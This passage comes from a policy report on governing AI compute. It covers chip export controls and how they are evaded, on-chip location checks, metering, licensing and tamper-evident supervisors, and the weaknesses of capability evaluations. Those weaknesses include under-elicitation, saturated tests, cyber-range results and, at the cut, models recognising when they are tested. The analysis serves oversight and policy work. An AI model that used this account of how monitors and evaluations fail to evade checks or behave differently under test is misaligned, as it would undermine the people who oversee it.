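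The rule covers diversion as well as rental. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the rule describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Stan says that American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports, and that the remote-access rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media.

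### Doubts about enforcement

A supplier breaks the remote-access rule only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use, so a customer's convincing false identity could protect both the customer and the supplier. The rule on linked data centres is also uncertain in practice. Morrison Foerster defines them as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A developer could rent 700 H100s at each of several sites and hide the connections between the sites from their operators.

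Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Under the rule, those that don't may "face future export restrictions". This would deter an operator that plans to expand more than one that already has all the chips it wants. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable, so an operator may challenge them.

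Stan reports that the US threatened import restrictions and further licence requirements against countries that tolerate evasion. The threat gives the five governments a reason to cooperate, but smugglers could move to another country. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions how the US chose the countries and whether it has the capacity to enforce the rule.

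The Bureau of Industry and Security must enforce a remote access rule that it did not write. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Powers (2026) writes in *Mind the Gap* that the Commerce Department has been stressing enforcement while engaging less with industry. That seems a poor approach for this rule, because cloud companies hold most of the information about who is renting chips.

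Supporters consider the rule long overdue. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had exploited such loopholes for years. Businesses reacted before anyone had enforced the rule. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers had delayed or cancelled, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Nvidia reportedly told partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put related loans on hold. The Business Times noted that the cost of renting a B300 had fallen by 7 percent since the end of October, to $7.19 an hour, and that Asian data centres were approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones. Much of the rule's effect, at least in the first weeks, seems to have come from fear of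 losing access to American chips.

### The few companies that everyone depends on

Export controls matter largely because Chinese developers can't easily buy equally good chips at home. A leading AI chip depends on TSMC's factories and ASML's lithography machines, which print the circuits. It also needs fast memory beside the processor, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of that memory. Barnett and colleagues put the number of factories producing advanced AI chips in the dozens.

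This concentration gives a few governments unusual power. The US also claims authority over many foreign-made chips because companies design or make them with American technology, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule kept the claim's worldwide reach. The rule makes it harder for a chip factory to declare that a chip isn't meant for data centres so that it can accept an unapproved designer's order. A Chinese company with an excellent design may therefore have nowhere abroad to get it made.

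China would need to replace each of these suppliers to escape the controls completely. If it had good lithography but too little memory, it would still be short of finished chips, so the controls can still work if China overcomes one bottleneck. But Chinese chips don't have to match Nvidia's to be useful. If a domestic chip were a third as fast as an H100, a developer could use three times as many and accept higher electricity bills and harder engineering. Production volume therefore matters as much as chip quality.

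Chinese companies' behaviour suggests that domestic chip production falls well short of demand. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans after the new US rules, while China pushed harder for self-reliance. If domestic chips were plentiful, companies would not need to cut their plans or pay $2.8 million for a smuggled rack. A better sign that the third assumption had failed would be a leading Chinese developer training its largest model on schedule using only domestic chips.

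### Whether the controls slow anyone down

The most specific evidence is a forecast. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot AI expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Moonshot has an interest in how governments see the controls.

If the forecast is right, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. Slower releases alone would then add about three months of delay on average, and six months for users just before a new release. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a higher figure, with Chinese models up to nine months behind their competitors, but attributes the threat to several pressures, including a crackdown on distillation.

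These pressures are hard to separate in the case of Z.AI, another Chinese developer. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One of The Business Times' sources said better safeguards against distillation had contributed to the delay, and that the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let the model match others three or four times as large. If that is true, the company has partly made up for scarce chips with better engineering.

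The record before November is also weak evidence of whether export controls work. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) reported in July that China had made major advances despite years of controls. But Chinese companies could rent the restricted chips during those years, so we can infer little about what they could have done without the chips. The months after February 2027 should be a better test if the US enforces the rule.

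### Strict controls or calibrated ones

Critics argue that strict export controls help China's chip industry by giving it customers. A Chinese chipmaker competing with Nvidia would normally struggle to persuade developers to rewrite their software for an unfamiliar product. Developers who can't get Nvidia chips have to buy domestic ones, and their money and complaints help the manufacturer improve. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers may respond to the November rule by moving training back to China, which would increase the pressure to buy domestic chips.

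The alternative is to calibrate the controls by selling China enough older chips to weaken demand for Chinese-made ones while withholding the best. The January policy on the H200 resembles this approach. Parekh similarly argues that the US government chose to permit much of the Malaysian business and had good reasons to do so.

A simple model shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a developer has 1/k of the compute that a capability requires. Each year, better algorithms cut the requirement by a factor of r and the developer's supply grows by a factor of g. It will reach the capability after

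t = log(k) / log(r × g) years.

Suppose that under calibrated controls the developer has a tenth of the compute it needs and its supply doubles each year. If r is 3, the delay is about 1.3 years. Strict controls might leave it with only a thirtieth of what it needs, but cause domestic production to expand so fast that its supply quadruples each year. The delay is then about 1.4 years. The strict policy adds only about a month of delay and results in a much larger rival industry, which would make the next round of controls less effective.

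These growth rates are invented, and different rates would change the conclusion. If strict controls raised annual growth only from 2 to 2.5, the delay would be about 1.7 years. China also had strong reasons to build its own industry after 2022 whatever the US did next, so an extra restriction may now add little to its motivation. Lithography and memory limit how quickly it can build that industry. Strict chip controls therefore make the most sense while controls on manufacturing equipment remain effective, and calibrated ones become more attractive as Chinese factories overcome those limits.

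## Controls built into AI chips

Export controls and registries depend heavily on people reporting honestly what happened to a chip after its sale. Hardware-enabled mechanisms could replace some of that trust with technical evidence. These are functions built into or attached to a chip that report, verify or limit its use. Proposals range from simple checks of which country a chip is in to a second processor beside the chip that supervises everything it does.

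### Where a chip is

Signals can't travel faster than light, so the time a chip takes to answer a message limits how far away it can be. Location verification by signal delay, or ping-based verification, uses this limit in three steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that the right chip answered, and measures the round trip.

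Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back:

maximum distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

A 10 ms round trip therefore places the chip within 1,500 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be on the Chinese mainland, which is more than 2,000 km away. The same response time to a server in Hanoi wouldn't rule out the mainland, because the city is under 150 km from the Chinese border. To rule it out from Hanoi, the chip would have to respond in less than a millisecond. Using several servers can narrow the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

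Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. A fast response is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, provided the secret key is still inside it. A slow response could come from a smuggled chip or from one that is where it should be but has a poor connection.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found that this method is less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough to help enforce export controls. IAPS also judged that the method could work with software alone, at fairly low cost. According to Ansari, the report estimated that a network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has a secure area that could handle the signing.

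In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared signal delay with the alternatives, as one of them explained to Tavenner (2026). They looked for methods that were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only signal delay and physical inspections met all four criteria. Video inspections, mailed-in chips, inventory software and GPS all fell short on security. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay did. They still recommended inspections as a supplement. A failed location check only gives officials a lead, which someone has to follow up. That job would fall to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes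 as extremely short of resources.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is infeasible at scale and that a chip's location means little without context. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The second objection is stronger because location checks, like registries, can't show who is renting a chip.

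### Tracking in law and in practice

In the US, the main proposal is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. The bill would require security mechanisms on advanced chips before export and make exporters report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. On 8 December 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) lists the Chip Security Act as one of three chip bills in the package. The House could vote on the defence bill within days, but it is not yet law.

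The Chip Security Act may turn out weaker than its name suggests. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), allows software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including "periodic" audits, and lets the Commerce Department choose among them. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, makes the sensible objection that periodic audits needn't be surprise audits, so an owner could prepare for them. The department would have a year to impose the requirement, using techniques that are already feasible when the law passes, which probably limits it to location checks and inspections for now. The requirement would apply only to chips exported or transferred abroad in future, not to those already in China.

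Industry has given mixed accounts of whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm the account.

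Nvidia's later actions support Foster's account. On 30 November it said it would require non-US "neoclouds", companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to verify where their chips are with its Fleet Intelligence software. The service had been largely optional until then, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*, and the results are meant for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. The software combines server data with communication delays and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is about half a percent of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's count.

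Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no start date, and that CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best. That is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China. The tool's focus on non-US neoclouds is a bigger weakness. CSET's researchers point out that a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before reaching the user, and a smuggler at any of those stages need not be a neocloud.

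### Counting operations and licensing them

An on-chip meter would count the operations a chip performs, protect the total from tampering, and report it with a digital signature. A regulator could then check a developer's claim about training compute without relying on the developer's figures.

No single chip will come close to a legal threshold. An H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed would need about 800 years to perform 10^25 FLOP, so the regulator has to add up reports from thousands of chips and know which operations belonged to the same training run. The chips must also avoid counting the same work twice. Metering therefore also requires accounting across chips, which even a perfect counter on every chip would not provide.

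Nvidia's H100 chips already have debugging counters for floating-point operations, memory access and power use. Ansari considers these counters the cheapest starting point but the weakest protection against an owner who wants to falsify the totals. Barnett and colleagues found no working prototype of a meter built for governance.

A time-limited operating licence uses a similar counter to control whether the chip keeps working. The chip generates a random number and sends it to a licensing authority, which returns a signed licence containing the number and an allowance of time or computation. The chip checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuits, then uses up the allowance as it works. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until it receives a new licence. The random number prevents an owner from using the same licence twice.

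One design described by Ansari would spread 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each able to halt an essential piece of logic. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so all of them would use less than 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion. A proposal from the research organisation RAND would instead cut an unlicensed chip to 1 percent of its normal performance, so a month's training run would take more than eight years. Parts of the idea are familiar, since Intel has sold a product that switches processor features on and off for commercial reasons.

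If smugglers divert a licensed chip, the authority can refuse to renew its licence, but the chip will work until the current licence expires. About 10,000 H100s could perform 10^25 FLOP in a month, so smugglers who obtained them just after a 90-day renewal could complete three runs of that size before the licences expired. Weekly licences would prevent this, but if the authority's servers failed for a week, every legitimate data centre that depended on them could shut down.

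Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. The licence would have to be verified before the chip could connect. No US law requires anything like this now.

### A supervisor in a sealed enclosure

The most flexible proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a secure enclosure that holds an AI chip, its memory and a second processor, called the guarantee processor. Several chips could also share one enclosure. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can read and encrypt the data and sign statements about it.

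Suppose a developer promises to keep a training run below 10^25 FLOP. The guarantee processors on all the chips record the work, combine their counts and sign the total. The regulator checks the signatures and learns the total, but not the model's parameters or training data. The processors could also confirm which dataset the developer used, or that the chips did no undeclared work. If someone opens the enclosure, sensors trigger the erasure of the secret keys, and the chip can no longer produce valid statements.

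The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, for instance by preventing an unapproved training run from starting. Members who only want to check on each other can leave enforcement out of their agreement.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, covers hardware built into new chips, hardware added to existing ones, and versions that change only firmware or software. The designers Ansari quotes were confident that some version was feasible, but expected early ones to have weaker security and simpler rules. Nobody has published a measurement of how much the guarantee processor would slow the AI chip, and the size of that slowdown could decide whether any company accepts it.

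| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Existing performance counters | Already in chips such as the H100 | Easiest to falsify |
| Security blocks spread across the chip | Thousands of copies, so one failure matters less | No protective barrier around them |
| Guarantee processor in an enclosure | Designers can concentrate protection on one barrier | Single point of failure, and an unknown loss of speed |

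Ansari suggests using existing counters for domestic rules, where cloud companies cooperate, and enclosures for international agreements. This seems sensible because a regulator can usually inspect a domestic company if the counters look wrong.

### The gap between treaties and technology

In the April 2026 study, Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Ansari defined these mechanisms broadly, including inspections and export controls, and rated each by how soon people could use it.

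| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, physical inspections, export controls |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks by software, chip registries, customer identification |
| Needs research and development | On-chip metering, proof of training, FlexHEG, hardware off-switches |
| Speculative | Joint cryptographic control of training runs, limits on connections between chips |

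The mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty are also the least mature. Domestic regulators can rely on cloud companies within their jurisdiction, but rival governments need evidence that neither side can fake. Four of the six mechanisms on Ansari's core list for a treaty still need research: metering, FlexHEG, off-switches and proof of training, in which a verifier replays parts of a run from saved snapshots of the model. The other two, inspections and controls on the chip supply chain, can begin much sooner, so governments could start a treaty with inspections while engineers work on the rest.

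The ratings are one person's judgement of published work, and companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in private. Experts consulted for the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* disagreed even more widely about hardware that rival states could use to check on each other. The most optimistic expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought it impossible.

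Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take chip companies 18 months to four years to develop, and about four more years to spread widely enough. If work had begun in April 2026, the mechanisms would be in place five and a half to eight years later, between late 2031 and early 2034. Governments need leverage over chip manufacturing to make companies adopt the new designs, and in Ansari's scenarios they lose it between about 2032 and 2036. If they lost it around 2032, only the fastest projects would finish in time.

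### Three kinds of adversary

A control that works against a company trying to save money might fail against a government. Ansari separates three classes of adversary by what they can do and what a defence against them has to achieve.

| Adversary | What it can do | What a good defence achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial company | Exploit mistakes in software or licensing | Makes evasion cost more than compliance |
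| Well-resourced non-state group | Interfere physically with selected chips | Makes evasion cost more than compliance |
| State | Use specialised laboratories, or compromise the supply chain | Leaves evidence that inspectors can find |

Existing protections, such as checks that a chip runs only approved firmware, could in principle stop most companies. They are less useful against someone who has the chip in a laboratory, because Nvidia designed them to isolate cloud customers from one another. Ansari also suspects that 40,000 transistors are too few for a security block that must resist physical tampering. If so, the half-percent estimate above is too low.

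Nobody knows how to build a chip that a determined state could never alter, but a state would struggle to alter thousands of chips one at a time. Ansari therefore sets tamper evidence as the standard instead of tamper-proofing. A tamper-evident chip may not prevent tampering, but the tampering leaves traces that an inspector can find. The International Atomic Energy Agency works on a similar principle when it checks whether countries have diverted nuclear material.

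Suppose a state has altered 1,000 of its 10,000 declared chips. If inspectors examine 30 at random and always recognise an altered one, they have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. If they recognise only half of the altered chips they examine, 60 checks give nearly the same chance. The standard therefore depends less on the engineers and more on the inspectors, who have to arrive before the state finishes the forbidden work. It also offers little protection if a state compromises the design or factory, because every chip would already be altered when it shipped and no seal would be broken.

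### Chips without the controls

Engineers can add software location checks to some chips already in use, but they can't add new circuits to them. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 2.4 × 10^23 in five and a half years, the shortest time in which the new mechanisms might spread. About 230 of today's H100s, none of which would have a meter, could do that much computation in a month.

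The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests fitting existing equipment with tamper-detecting power meters and monitors for the connections between chips. These devices can measure how much electricity a chip uses and how it communicates, but not what it is computing. They also can't monitor chips that officials haven't found.

### One flaw in every chip

Because identical chips share the same flaws, a weakness in the guarantee processor could affect millions of chips at once, and manufacturers can't always repair hardware with an update. If a cryptographic method built into the circuits becomes unsafe, owners may have to replace the chips. Ansari points to SGX, an area of Intel's processors that Intel designed to be secure but in which researchers repeatedly found vulnerabilities.

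FlexHEG's guarantee processor would be open-source so that anyone could look for mistakes. The UN board calls for several countries to audit the hardware and software together, which would also help show that no government had inserted a backdoor. But confirming that the factory built exactly the published design is harder than auditing the design, so the auditors would need to test finished chips too.

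### Who holds the switch

Remote disablement is the most contentious part of these proposals. A country that depended on American chips would give the US a way to turn off computers in that country's hospitals and banks as well as its AI laboratories. Ansari notes that even the International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for AI verification, works with the consent of its members and can't shut down a reactor remotely. FlexHEG's designers concede that fully automatic enforcement on the chip is unlikely to be feasible, partly because countries would see it as violating their sovereignty.

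The proposed solution is to share the authority, so that a licence needs approval from all or a majority of a group of governments. If five governments must all approve each renewal, any one of them can shut the chips down by refusing, which is the power the arrangement was meant to remove. If three approvals are enough, stopping a renewal takes three refusals. If one approval is enough, a government that breaks the agreement can renew its own chips. A majority rule is the most reasonable of these, though a country with few allies in the group would still have cause to worry. No one has worked out a detailed design, including what happens when a government doesn't answer in time.

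Central control could also be misused at home. Ansari lists three risks: large AI companies could shape the rules to keep out competitors, regulators could suppress academic and open-source research, and authoritarian governments could use the system against their opponents. Sharing authority between governments does little to prevent this if they all want the same thing. A narrower mechanism helps more. A chip that can only report which country it is in gives officials much less power than one that needs their permission to run, and it also avoids most of the sovereignty problem.

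Privacy-preserving proofs could let a developer show officials that a model passed a test, or that a training run stayed below a threshold, without showing anyone the model. The H100 already has a secure mode for computing on private data, but according to the sources Ansari reviewed, it did not yet work across several chips, and frontier training uses thousands. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, were still too slow for training runs. The UN board also doubts that existing secure hardware would keep secrets from every state. For the most sensitive work, it suggests neutral data centres that rival governments would build and guard together.

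## Capability evaluations as triggers for action

Controls on chips can limit how much compute a developer uses for training, but finding out what the finished model can do takes a capability evaluation. The evaluation becomes a trigger if its result obliges the developer to act. The case for using compute thresholds as a first filter depends on this later evaluation.

### From a danger to a required action

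To build a trigger, a developer or regulator defines a danger, chooses a test as a proxy for it, sets a threshold score, and specifies what must happen when a model crosses that threshold. Leading developers publish such rules in frontier AI safety frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. Many of the rules are if-then commitments. For example, if a model could meaningfully help novices make a biological weapon, the developer will tighten security, restrict deployment and monitor use in real time.

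The table gives three recent definitions. The one for cyberattacks comes from OpenAI. The two for chemical and biological weapons come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1.

| Threshold | Danger | Developer's judgement in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical | The model develops working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out a novel attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal | Could not rule it out for the Astra model |
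| Anthropic, CB-1 | The model meaningfully helps someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon | Mythos 5.1 has this capability |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | The model replaces the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon | Mythos 5.1 falls short, with some uncertainty |

Testers can't stage most of these events. For example, they can't ask a hundred novices to make a nerve agent and count how many succeed. They use written questions, simulated networks or expert judgement instead, so a capability test is still a proxy, though usually a closer one than FLOP.

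The choice of score matters too. Suppose a model completes a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A rule that required success in most attempts would clear it. But if its attempts are independent, an attacker who can try five times has an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83

A threshold for misuse should therefore reflect what a model achieves over several attempts, not its average.

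The required action also varies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development at the Critical level until safeguards and security meet a matching standard. Other rules only require more safeguards. For example, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with cyberattacks and set a stricter limit for accounts it considered high-risk. In the company's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still did not refuse about one request in 12, so the safeguards around the model have to catch some of those.

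OpenAI acted without waiting for proof that Astra had crossed the threshold. Several developers did the same in 2025, releasing new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This is a sensible default because it puts the burden of a poor test on the developer, but the developer still decides how much doubt is enough to act on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

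### What a negative result is worth

A positive result in a test of a dangerous task is much stronger evidence than a negative one. Completing the task shows that the model can do it, but a model may fail either because it lacks the ability or because the testers didn't bring it out.

Suppose testers think there is a 20 percent chance that a new model is dangerous, and their test never flags a harmless one. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous. If the test catches 80 percent of the dangerous models, it flags 160 and misses 40. The 800 harmless models also test negative, so 40 of the 840 models that test negative, or about 5 percent, are dangerous. If the test catches only 40 percent, it misses 120, and the share rises to 120 of 920, or about 13 percent.

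In general, if p is the initial probability of danger and s is the share of dangerous models the test catches:

P(dangerous, given a negative result) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

| Share of dangerous models caught | Remaining risk, starting from 20% | Remaining risk, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 5% |
| 80% | 5% | 17% |
| 40% | 13% | 38% |
| 0% | 20% | 50% |

The right-hand column becomes more relevant as models improve. If a developer's last model nearly crossed a threshold, 20 percent is probably too low a starting estimate for the next one.

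As with searches for hidden data centres, combining tests helps only if they don't all fail together. Passing three tests that each catch 40 percent of dangerous models would cut the chance that a model is dangerous from 20 percent to about 5 percent if the tests' misses were independent, but only to 13 percent if all three missed the same models.

False alarms happen, usually because a test is easier than causing the real harm. If the 80 percent test also flagged 5 percent of harmless models, it would flag 40 of them along with the 160 dangerous ones. A flagged model would have an 80 percent chance of being dangerous, which is still ample reason to act.

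Nobody knows the value of s for a real evaluation, because measuring it would require a collection of models already known to be dangerous. The best available guide to s is evidence about how tests go wrong.

### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is the use of tools, prompting or further training to bring out a model's best performance. When testers do too little of it, the result reflects their own limits as well as the model's.

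In September 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen tested whether 18 AI models could break into a corporate network, giving each an attacker's machine but no supporting software. It scored them carefully, using network and security logs rather than the models' own claims. Only Anthropic's Claude Mythos took full control. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the firm then gave the 15th-placed model an attack harness, which is software that organises a model's tools and steps, and that the model then matched Mythos. A regulator who relied on the first ranking would have cleared 17 models, including at least one that could match the leader once it had a harness.

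Testers can also give a model too little computation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, limits each task in its main set of short cyber tests to 2.5 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that this limit keeps results comparable over time but understates what models can do. AISI allowed 100 million tokens in larger simulations, and performance was still rising at that limit. A fixed low budget is therefore a poor choice for deciding whether a model is safe to release, even though it works well for plotting a trend.

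The number of attempts matters for testers as it does for attackers. If a model succeeds at a task 30 percent of the time, a tester who tries once has a 70 percent chance of missing the capability. With ten attempts, that chance falls to about 3 percent.

Even a careful tester may bring out some models' abilities better than others'. According to The Decoder, AISI acknowledged that it had not tuned its tests for open-weight models and might slightly underestimate those models.

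### Tests that are too easy or too narrow

An easy test is useful while models fail it, because a model that can't exploit a simple flaw probably can't take over a hardened network. Once a model passes, the test no longer rules out the more difficult attack, and testers need a harder test. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when many models score near the maximum, so that it barely distinguishes between them.

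AISI's short tests have nearly reached that point. The institute estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that the model can complete 80 percent of the time. The longest task in the tests would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with the low token limit. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate time horizons.

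Developers can refresh a saturated test with new problems. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, reports that the model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39 percent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The gap could mean that the new flaws are harder, or that the model had already learned about the old ones. Either way, the perfect score was weak evidence of how well the model would handle unfamiliar software.

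Narrow tests have the opposite problem, because a model can fail them and still be dangerous in some other way. Capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model finds and exploits a weakness to retrieve hidden text, mostly test one skill at a time, while a real attack may combine dozens of steps across several machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that multiple-choice benchmarks can inflate scores because models find shortcuts to the answers.

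### Cyber ranges from April to December 2026

To test whole attacks, AISI built cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. A full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range in April 2026. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16.

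Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, a range that imitates industrial control systems. AISI warned against reading too much into this, because the model had got stuck in the office part of the network and never properly faced the industrial part. The negative result was out of date about a month later, when a newer version of the same model finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest was Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a test of whether a model can find its own way into a network with no deliberately planted route. The models had network access but no login details for the company's systems, and AISI gave them a goal without telling them how to reach it.

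| Reported | Model | Range | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
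| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the December results. The run counts come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), which adds that an unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the cyber range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer". The typical run took longer than the five hours in Shanklin's headline. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

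Several features of the range made the attack easier than a real one. Its machines had automatic protection, but no human or AI defenders responded to alarms. AISI had turned off some Windows security features because they worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first taking over the outer machines. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could get the models to do.

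Other limits may cause the results to understate the danger. Zorz notes that better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the models' performance. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which may be the more common danger.

The result is directly relevant to the second part of OpenAI's definition of Critical, a novel attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal. It is weaker evidence for the first part, which concerns many real critical systems, because the test used one simulated company. An official deciding on precautions would not need to settle whether the models meet the first part, because their consistent success already makes the earlier failures a poor basis for reassurance.

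How capable a model appears depends heavily on the choice of test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation from September, found little difference between two models on individual network attacks, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 100 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 94 percent. On AISI's Zero Energy test, Astra succeeded every time and Sol never did, so the easier tasks had hidden most of the difference between them. Irregular also reported that the capabilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". That doesn't contradict AISI's result, since the targets differed and Zero Energy had weaknesses of its own. Still, anyone who had taken the September finding as a general limit on Astra would have had to reconsider within three months.

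### Test conditions and real use

A model can behave differently in a test because the test presents the task in a different form. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared formats including multiple-choice questions, open-ended answers, and models working through supporting software. Measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats. A correction based on one format is unlikely to fix this, because the paper found that the size of the gap was unpredictable and its direction differed between safety and capability.

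The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which researchers trained models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as supporting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed. In another study, models that did well on medical benchmarks still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

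The two studies show that a small change after testing can alter a model in ways the original test won't detect. That is reason enough to doubt a test of a plain chatbot when customers will use the same model as an agent with access to their files and networks. But neither study concerns catastrophe, and a wrong medical answer is poor evidence about the risks from pathogens or cyberattacks.

### Models that recognise tests

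Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a harder problem. Testers can make a simulated company more realistic, but a capable model may still notice what they leave out.

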